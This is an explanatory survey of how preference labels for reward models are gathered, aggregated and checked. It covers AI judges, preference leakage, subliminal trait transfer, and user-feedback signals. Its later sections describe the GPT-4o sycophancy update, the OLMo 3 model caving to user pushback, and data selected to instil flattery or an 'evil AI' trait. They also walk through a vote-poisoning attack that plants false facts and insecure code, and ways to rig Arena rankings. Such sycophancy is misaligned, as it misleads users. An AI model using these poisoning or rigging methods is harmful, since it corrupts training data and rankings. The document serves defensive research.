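*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, the instructions or even the day of the week. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them.

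With hidden context, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

The Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 55 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But B beats C every time, so B wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons on average and A wins only 55 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, but it would have ranked A first if the developer had left out C. B may well be the better compromise, but the result depends on which answers are in the dataset.

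Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is safe if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the scores then rank answers by their average value to people. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes, but not when a group finds one particular answer harmful.

No method can always recover the average effect from comparisons alone. If the 40 per cent in the first example lost half a unit instead of five units, A's average effect would be +0.4, but every label would stay the same.

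### Majority vote, or dropping contested pairs

The table shows how six treatments would handle the 60/40 pair.

| Treatment | Data it needs | Result for the 60/40 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Several labels per pair | A wins outright |
| Dropping contested pairs | Several labels per pair | The model learns nothing from it |
| Soft labels | Vote shares | A leads by 0.41 |
| Predicting a spread | Vote shares, ideally with ratings of each answer | A leads, unless ratings or a penalty for spread put B ahead |
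| Separate models for groups | Each labeler's group | A for one group, B for the other, if the split follows the groups |
| Explicit voting or welfare rule | Depends on the rule, often strength of preference | A by majority, B by average effect |

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of handling disagreement between labelers. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each answer. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained seven language models on each version with DPO, and had an AI judge score the results.

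| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

The versions differed greatly in size. Keeping every rating gave about three times as much data as taking one per answer. People disagreed on about 85 per cent of answers, so the version limited to unanimous answers was very small, which could explain much of its poor result. But averaging also leaves one rating per answer, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. This suggests that majority voting lost useful information, although three people using a five-point scale will often produce no majority. Toxicity is also only one measure, and the least toxic model may not be the one that best represents the raters.

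Majority labels can also make a reward model overconfident. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 apart when labelers agreed, and still 1.34 apart when labelers strongly preferred opposite responses.

The evidence for dropping disputed pairs is stronger when the disagreement is noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) added artificial noise to preferences and found filtering the most effective remedy, though filtering also removes real differences in values.

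### Soft labels and predicted spreads

A soft label records the share of votes for an answer, such as 0.6, instead of a single verdict. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority labels on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. For a small Llama model, soft labels lowered accuracy from 75.9 to 71.7 per cent with MultiPref data but raised it from 77.7 to 79.4 per cent with HelpSteer3 data. The paper's main objection to soft labels is that they can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0.41 could mean that everyone slightly prefers A, or that two camps strongly disagree.

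Other reward models predict a spread as well as a mean. In the most common version, each answer's score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether such a model could tell contested pairs from agreed ones. Given one of each from MultiPref, it ranked them correctly 61.5 per cent of the time, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A standard model trained on majority labels did so 45.8 per cent of the time. The two models were equally good at predicting preferences.

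Siththaranjan and colleagues tested an earlier version of this approach, using reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. One of the range-predicting models did worse, at 32.1 per cent, but scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range cut the rate to 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

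Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone can't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. They therefore add two coarse labels per answer, one for whether it clears a low quality threshold and one for whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer clears the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Only one normal distribution fits, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.95.

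With these extra labels, RewardBench accuracy rose from 73.2 to as much as 82.1 per cent on MultiPref and from 78.7 to as much as 83.8 per cent on HelpSteer3. But on another benchmark, one version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2 per cent, below the 59.3 per cent for plain soft labels. The extra labels came from another reward model or an AI judge, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger scorer. A single scorer's opinion is also weak evidence of how much people differ. Coarse ratings from several people would be a fairer test.

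Another weakness of a normal distribution is that its mean is also its midpoint, so in the 60/40 case a model that correctly predicts 60 per cent of votes for A has to give A the higher mean. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains a model to predict a probability for each step on a rating scale, which can represent two separate camps of labelers. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models, but better accuracy doesn't show that the predicted camps exist.

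### Separate groups and explicit rules

Who the labelers are affects what a model learns. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated the same answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale.)

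Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Keeping all ratings instead of taking the majority changed the toxicity score by 0.084, so the method of combining labels affected toxicity more than the labelers' gender did.

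A developer could use such differences to train a model for each group. But people within each group also disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44, so a model trained on women's ratings would still conflict with the judgments of many women. The developer would also have to store sensitive personal details and decide which model each user gets.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a small set of reward models without predefined groups. The share of models that score a response higher should match the share of people who prefer it, so for the pair where labelers split 60/40 in favor of A, three of five models would score A higher. The paper proves that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average error allowed. The developer still has to decide which model the chatbot should follow.

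An explicit rule makes that decision openly. Maximizing the average effect or protecting the worst-off group selects B, while majority rule selects A. Averaging requires preference strengths that are comparable between people, and it rewards exaggeration. The Borda count can also give labelers a reason to misreport their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective already contains such a rule, whether or not the developer chose it. It also relays the point that the comparison with voting is limited, because elections have a fixed list of candidates while a language model can always write another answer. The case for explicit rules here is theoretical, with no measured gain to compare with the others.

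### When several answers are acceptable

Asking people to pick one answer can make them appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt separately. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking one winner would have discarded an answer that most of the judges accepted.

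That figure is not very striking, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would still have given about 80 per cent of prompts two or more majority-supported answers. The study also reports that one answer position seemed to dominate when only winning answers were counted, but 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so the tie-breaking rule may explain this.

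The participants' written reasons are better evidence that discarded answers can reflect a coherent view. For a question about speaking Malay at a private company, some participants accepted an answer because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits. The study's point about question format also holds, because people accepted more than one answer in 70.1 per cent of cases, which a forced choice could not have recorded.

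### The case for a single standard

Some developers see disagreement mainly as a sign of poor specification. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward-model project, found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught its models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Clear labeling rules and verified data improved results on all its benchmarks. A product also has to behave in one definite way. If a user asks how to physically discipline a pet, the chatbot can't both refuse and comply, and the company is responsible for the result.

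Coyne's account of the labelers' role helps to decide when this argument applies. One label per pair is appropriate if the labelers extend the developer's standard, and can be appropriate if they supply evidence about an objective fact. If they are there to show what a community finds offensive, the developer wants to know the vote share. If they have authority to settle the matter, majority rule is a natural starting point but needs a moral defense.

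Stricter criteria can also produce agreement without making the labels more useful. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that focused on getting labelers to agree when classifying television violence. The team's scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Written criteria may fail to separate good answers from better ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria ended in ties.

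The argument for a single standard is strongest for safety rules, where a developer should state its policy openly instead of leaving it to whichever labelers it hired. The argument is weaker for length and format, which users could choose for themselves. A single standard can also allow for more than one opinion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes models that present a range of reasonable views in one answer. For example, a chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent can explain that Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia was formed in 1963.

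### What the dataset has to keep

Most of these options are impossible if the developer saves only the winning answer. *Diverging Preferences* could study its two datasets only because their creators supplied individual labels that they hadn't published before. The record of the Paris pair already keeps every original label with its strength, a stable labeler ID and the version of the instructions. To leave the choice open, a dataset also needs:

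- separate values for a tie, "cannot judge" and no response
- ideally, a coarse rating of each answer
- the quality to judge, such as helpfulness or harmlessness
- background details that labelers have agreed to share

The public HelpSteer3-Preference data includes individual scores, so users can calculate vote shares among the labels that remained after filtering. But without labeler IDs, they can't check whether one person's choices follow a pattern or compare groups of labelers.

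Labelers' background details need more protection than the rest of the data. Some of the older age bands among the 20 participants in *Hidden Consensus* contained only one person, so publishing age alongside each label could identify that person. A developer can store background details separately and release only results for larger groups.

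## Checking labels made by AI models

Developers label many preference pairs by having an AI judge, rather than a person, choose between the two answers. One judge may label a whole dataset, so any bias it has can affect all of it, whereas a careless human labeler affects only their own labels.

### From prompt to label

The developer first writes the judge's prompt, which contains the user's request, the two answers, the principles for choosing between them and the required format for the verdict. For the Paris pair, one principle could be to prefer the answer that is correct and adds nothing the user didn't ask for. Like labelers' instructions, the principles need a version number.

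Some AI judges are influenced by the order of the answers, so a careful developer asks twice and swaps the answers the second time. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026) used this method in one of its experiments. The researchers called the answers M and I, which they thought would cause less position bias, and recorded the probability the judge gave each letter. They averaged each answer's probabilities across both orders and marked the answer with the higher average as preferred.

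Suppose a judge gives answer B a probability of 0.7 when B comes second and 0.9 when it comes first. The average is 0.8, so the label is B, or 0.8 as a soft label. If the probabilities are instead 0.35 and 0.85, the average is 0.6 and the label is still B, even though the judge chose whichever answer came first. The developer should save both probabilities so that this difference can be seen later. If the judge's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the developer can run the judge several times and count the verdicts.

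Anthropic introduced preference labeling by AI models in 2022 as part of constitutional AI. A model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle from a written list, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices together with human labels for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning that uses preference labels from AI models is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

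AI labels are now common in the preference data for open models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3, an open model from Ai2. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of them. The developers labeled another 125,000 without a judge by assuming that the large model Qwen3-32B had written a better answer than the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, a shortcut called delta learning. A GPT judge labeled all the pairs for the older Tülu 3. Public documents don't allow a similar count for commercial models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

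### Position, length and style

To measure position bias, a developer can show the judge 1,000 pairs of answers in both orders. Suppose the judge picks the same answer in both orders on 850 pairs, whichever answer comes first on 120, and whichever comes second on 30. If the judge sees each pair only once, in random order, the 150 unstable labels add noise. A fixed order is worse, because a new model whose answer always comes first wins those 120 pairs regardless of content.

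The developer can test an AI judge for length bias by comparing how often people and the judge choose the longer answer. If people choose it on 60 per cent of pairs and the judge on 72 per cent, random mistakes can't explain the difference, because they would pull the judge's figure towards 50 per cent.

The benchmark RM-Bench tests whether good presentation can hide a mistake. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for two older reward models with 70 billion parameters. When both answers were equally well presented, one model picked the correct answer 80.0 per cent of the time and the other 76.5 per cent. When the wrong answer was better presented, their accuracy fell to 54.0 and 47.8 per cent, about as good as guessing. These results are for trained reward models, but the same pairs of answers can be used to test an AI judge.

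Judges may also favor their own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with rankings on Arena, where people vote. GPT-4 ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. A one-place difference for one model is very weak evidence. A better test would compare a judge's verdicts with people's on pairs that include the judge's own answers.

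### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence of what they call preference leakage, where a judge favors a model because that model was trained on output from the judge or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained copies of a small model on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the trained copies against one another.

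The score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose two equally good students each win 60 per cent of comparisons under their own teacher and 40 per cent under the other's. Each student's average is 50 per cent, so the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20 per cent. The table shows how the score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

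| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Answer writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

If the students are equally good, 23.6 per cent corresponds to win rates of about 62 and 38 per cent. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

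In the experiment closest to AI preference labeling, the large models only chose between two answers, and the small model learned from their choices through DPO. The score was 5.2 per cent, which corresponds to win rates of about 53 and 47 per cent. A developer who uses the same judge to label the training pairs and evaluate the finished model will therefore probably overstate the improvement, but by much less than if the model had copied the judge's answers.

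A low score doesn't prove that the judges are fair. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the average score was close to zero. This could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that both favored the same one. For example, if both gave GPT-4o's student 80 per cent of the wins, the score would be exactly zero.

Li and colleagues tried several remedies. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style cut one score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. In another experiment, they used human-labeled pairs to measure how often GPT-4 wrongly chose an answer from a related model and how often it wrongly rejected one. The first error rate was 17.8 points higher. Paraphrasing raised this gap to 18.7 points, while adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

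### Traits that readers can't see

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that readers can't see in that output. In the best-known experiment, researchers told a teacher model to love an animal, such as the owl, and had it write number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers named that animal as its favorite more often. The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student started as the same model.

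A model that rewords text can pass its own preferences to models trained on the result, even if the rewording is careful. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a preference for an animal paraphrased text unrelated to animals. Among student models trained on the paraphrases, preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points, but the effect for owls wasn't statistically significant. Developers who use a model to remove the style from answers should therefore record which model they used.

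Magistrali and colleagues tested whether labels alone can pass on a trait. A neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt. For each sequence, the researchers calculated how much its probability under a judge model increased when they told the judge to love a certain animal. They marked the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They then trained one model on these labels and another on the reversed labels, and asked both models about their favorite animal using 50 different wordings. The table shows how often the model trained on the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the model trained on the reversed labels did.

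| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the sequences, best and worst of five | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Ordinary verdicts on two sequences, in both orders | 0% | 12% | 34% |

These figures would be around 50 per cent if there were no effect, so the ordinary judge shifted the models in the wrong direction for all three animals. The experiment shows that labels can carry a trait when somebody selects them for it, but it is weak evidence that ordinary AI verdicts carry one.

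Blank and colleagues found a more worrying case in real training data. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent afterwards. Yet the dataset contained no obvious examples of giving in to a user. Only 4 per cent of it was longer conversations, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of those.

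The cause was mostly the delta learning pairs. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in at a rate of 35 per cent, which fell to 0.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. But larger models also tended to give in more, so part of this relationship could reflect differences in size or ability.

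The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged had less than half the effect of the full dataset, probably because many different models wrote the answers. In this case, knowing the source of the answers was more useful than checking the judge. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs barely helped because the signal was spread across the dataset.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method of looking for such traits before training. SALVE searches for instructions that would make a model behave as it would after training on the dataset. It first optimizes a block of numbers that takes the place of the model's written instructions, then prompts the model to put those numbers into words. It builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data. On number sequences generated by teacher models that favored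 a particular animal, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

SALVE was also tested on preference data selected with a technique from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The technique was used to choose, from 740,000 real pairs, the 25,000 whose labels best fitted a hidden instruction, either to flatter the user or to be an evil AI. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the instruction, but DPO on them increased the intended trait in all five models tested. In one run, SALVE recovered a text that began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." In another, on the flattery data, it produced a text in which a friend offers a good movie.

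On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE almost always returned generic instructions. A result that clearly points to a trait is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a harmless result doesn't rule out a problem with the dataset. Hu and colleagues tested only datasets deliberately built to carry a trait, and they expect messier real data to be harder.

### Combining people and AI judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) shows what people can add to AI labeling. Its developers collected 40 million public pairs and began by checking a small part of them. For each pair they checked, a language model drafted criteria for a good answer, and people corrected the criteria and chose the better answer. These people had to look up facts with a search engine. They could also consult AI models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

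Over eight rounds, the developers trained a reward model on AI labels, tested it on the human labels, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. Several AI judges labeled these pairs, with the answers in random order and up to eight similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt. Reward models and AI judges then filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help, which left 26 million.

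People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and perhaps far fewer. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

The developers compared the methods in the first round by training reward models and averaging their benchmark scores.

| Who checked the new pairs | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the answers | 0.4 |
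| People with written criteria | 1.1 |
| People with written criteria, search and AI tools | 3.2 |

The three human results come from a separate experiment, so small differences from the AI result mean little. Still, people without help did hardly better than AI judges, which suggests that the large gain came from giving people criteria and tools. The project's AI judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the weak result for AI alone may no longer hold.

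Agreement with the verified human labels followed a similar pattern. AI judges alone matched these labels on 75 per cent of objective pairs and 63 per cent of subjective ones. Giving the judges examples from people raised agreement to 93 and 84 per cent, while people without AI tools reached 81 and 76 per cent. But people had made the verified labels with AI help, so the comparison favors methods that use AI.

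### How to check a judge

A developer can qualify AI labels for a stated use in five steps:

1. Have people label a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, with at least two people per pair. Supervise them, because labelers who secretly consult a chatbot would make the judge look more accurate than it is.
2. Calculate how often the judge disagrees with people for each type of prompt, and compare this with how often people disagree with one another. Have an expert settle questions of fact.
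3. Run the judge on the sample in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.
4. Run a second judge from another model family. Have people check some of the pairs on which the two judges agree, as well as those on which they differ.
5. Record the judge's exact version, prompt, principles and settings, and save every verdict.

The breakdown by type matters because an average can hide poor agreement on one type of prompt. If the judge agrees with people on 85 per cent of 800 everyday prompts but only 55 per cent of 200 safety prompts, its overall agreement is still 79 per cent. The developer could accept the judge's labels for everyday prompts and have people label the safety prompts. With 200 pairs per type, the margin of error is about 5 to 7 points, so small differences between types may be due to chance.

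The judge's version matters because providers withdraw old models. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. Without saved verdicts, nobody could have checked Gemini 1.5's judgments afterwards. Each new version must be checked separately, even if the prompt stays the same.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Agreement between two judges is useful evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. The table compares judges whose mistakes are independent with judges that share half their mistakes, assuming each judge is wrong on 10 per cent of pairs.

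| | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the judges agree | 82% | 90% |
| Wrong labels among those pairs | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The judges that share mistakes agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on are wrong more than four times as often. Using another model family makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out, because different companies' models train on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's answers.

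High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge model's labels are correct. If the labelers and the judge both choose a confident answer with a false date, they agree on the wrong label. Even when the people are right, the judge's few errors can share a bias. A judge that matches people on 95 per cent of pairs but always picks the longer answer on the rest can train the reward model to favor length.

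A shared bias can also affect how developers measure success. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on part of a human-labeled dataset, had it label the rest, and gave more weight to the labels it was confident about. If the model gives the preferred answer in a pair a probability of 77 per cent, the weight is 2 × (0.77 − 0.5) = 0.54, and at 50 per cent it is zero.

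With only 20 per cent of the human labels, this method beat ordinary DPO in every test. But a reward model, not people, scored the results. If the small model and the reward model both favored longer answers, training could raise the score by making answers longer without making them better. A comparison by people who didn't know which model wrote which answer would be a better test.

### The right to use another company's model

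A developer also needs the right to train on a judge model's verdicts. AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to build competing models. Whether this covers a bare verdict such as "B" depends on the wording of the terms and perhaps on how a court interprets them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of violating its terms on a large scale. Distillation means training one model on another's output. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It described distillation as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. It said the three developers had also broken its regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

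Only part of Anthropic's accusation concerns judging. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1 per cent of the total, and some of those were for other tasks. Most of the rest targeted coding and software tool use. Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but it didn't publish the underlying logs.

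A developer who uses a commercial model as a judge should keep a copy of the terms in force when the data was labeled, along with any written permission. A buyer of AI-labeled data can ask the vendor for the same documents. Running an open model as the judge avoids account terms, but the model's licence may still restrict what the developer can train on its output.

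## Using feedback from ordinary users

Chatbot users provide preference data for free, in far larger amounts than any vendor could deliver, and about questions people actually ask. But the developer didn't choose or train these users and seldom knows why they gave a particular rating.

### What a click measures

A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked one answer when they read it. They may have checked the facts or just been glad to be told they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A request to regenerate an answer is harder to interpret, because the user may have spotted a mistake or may just want another version.

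The people who click also differ from those who don't. Suppose an answer pleases 8,000 of 10,000 users. If 1 per cent of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 4 per cent of the other 2,000 click thumbs-down, the developer gets 80 clicks of each kind. The answer seems to divide opinion evenly, although four in five users liked it.

Visitors to Arena compare answers directly and vote before the site reveals which models wrote them. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. These votes have biases too. In 2026, the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects its rankings for both biases, and a developer who trains on the raw votes would have to correct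 for them too.

Signals taken from users' behavior can mislead in less obvious ways. To score how well models respond to correction, Arena used to count how often they fixed a mistake right after a user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, so in September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

A chatbot company can use its own logs to find where an answer came from, but it knows much less about the label. In a record like the one for the Paris pair, the vendor and instructions fields would be empty. The labeler ID would be a user account, which a family might share or which might be one of many held by the same person. Users also judge answers to their own prompts, so they may favor answers that agree with them.

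### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's written instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, published on May 2, it said that it trains its models on several reward signals at once and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

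As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the click signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.66 if clicks count for 20 per cent of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70 if they count for half.

OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to make release decisions tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

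The user trial was a poor check on the new signal because it relied on similar evidence, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model trained to earn approval would tend to do well in it.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop training on clicks.

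The case is strong evidence that users' approval can hide a serious defect, but weaker evidence that clicks caused the defect. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes.

### Planting a false fact with votes

Nobody needed to cheat for GPT-4o to go wrong. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what a dishonest user could do with nothing but prompts and votes. Such a user can't write the model's answers, so the attack has to get the model to produce the false statement itself:

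1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin. On heads it should reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle, and on tails that no such species exists.
2. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the false statement appears and a thumbs-down when the true one does.
3. The developer later trains on these votes along with everyone else's.

The coin matters because a vote can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes gives, and has little effect if the model always gives it. Adding the question "What is a wag?" to the prompt strengthened the attack, probably because the model then linked the false answer to the question.

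Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. They mostly used KTO, a method that learns from votes on single answers instead of pairs of answers. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer, with the rate before training in brackets where the paper reports one.

| Attacker's aim | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
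|---|---|---|
| Belief in the invented animal | 65% (5%) | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34%) | No lasting effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The result for code is the most worrying, since the model wrote the insecure version without prompting. It could already turn off the check, and the votes only had to make it do so more often. Planting a new fact was much harder. Even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 didn't make the model repeat the falsehoods in its own words, and in a preliminary test with 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated them only 16 per cent of the time. With DPO, the effect on the choice between two answers was also much smaller, at around 11 per cent.

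Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share. A hundred were enough for a measurable effect on the financial news, and the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time when those hundred were mixed with 10,000 honest examples. But they ran that test only as a choice between two answers. Nobody has shown that a hundred votes would still work among ten million, where they would be a thousand times more dilute.

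The setup differs from a real product in other ways. The researchers simulated the logs instead of attacking a live service, and both models they trained had only about 7 billion parameters. They didn't test the safeguards of commercial systems, which may discard odd prompts or combine votes with other signals, as OpenAI does. The first step seems realistic, because GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43 per cent of coin flips. So the experiment shows that an attack through ordinary voting can work in principle, but not that one account could change ChatGPT for everyone.

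### Rigged votes on Arena

A high rank on Arena brings a model publicity, which gives its maker a reason to cheat. NVIDIA has also used some Arena votes for its reward models. If an attacker always votes for one model, a reward model trained on those votes may learn to favor that model's style.

The site hides the models' names, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could identify a given model more than 95 per cent of the time with well-chosen prompts, using little more than word counts. In a simulated attack on a copy of the voting records, they needed 3,127 votes to lift a model from fifth place to first. Because the site picks the models at random, getting that many chances took about 206,000 prompts. If the site had no defenses, the main expense would have been about $440 to build the program that recognizes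 the model.

An attacker promoting model A can save effort by also voting on pairs that don't include A. If A is just behind model B, a vote for a third model over B lowers B's score and helps A. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this method in simulation to improve models' ranks with only hundreds of rigged votes (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*).

Honest votes can distort a ranking too. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, raised one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding votes on prompts in Hungarian, a language it handled well. Every added vote could be sincere, so a check for dishonest voters would not catch this. A developer who trains on such data gets too many examples of whatever the attacker chose to ask about. Giving each language or topic a fixed weight limits the damage if the developer chooses the right categories.

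Working with a dataset of about 100,000 votes, Fleisig and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes to move a model up two or three places. They found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the same move on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, might take up to 100,000. None of the three teams tried to move the live rankings.

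Arena's operators worked with Huang and colleagues and said in the paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. They already limited how fast people could vote and tried to block bots, and they were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns.

The operators' statement is only weak evidence that nobody had cheated. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who followed the public ranking on all other pairs looked like an honest voter. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores made this attacker detectable again, but also made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

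### Who reads the conversations

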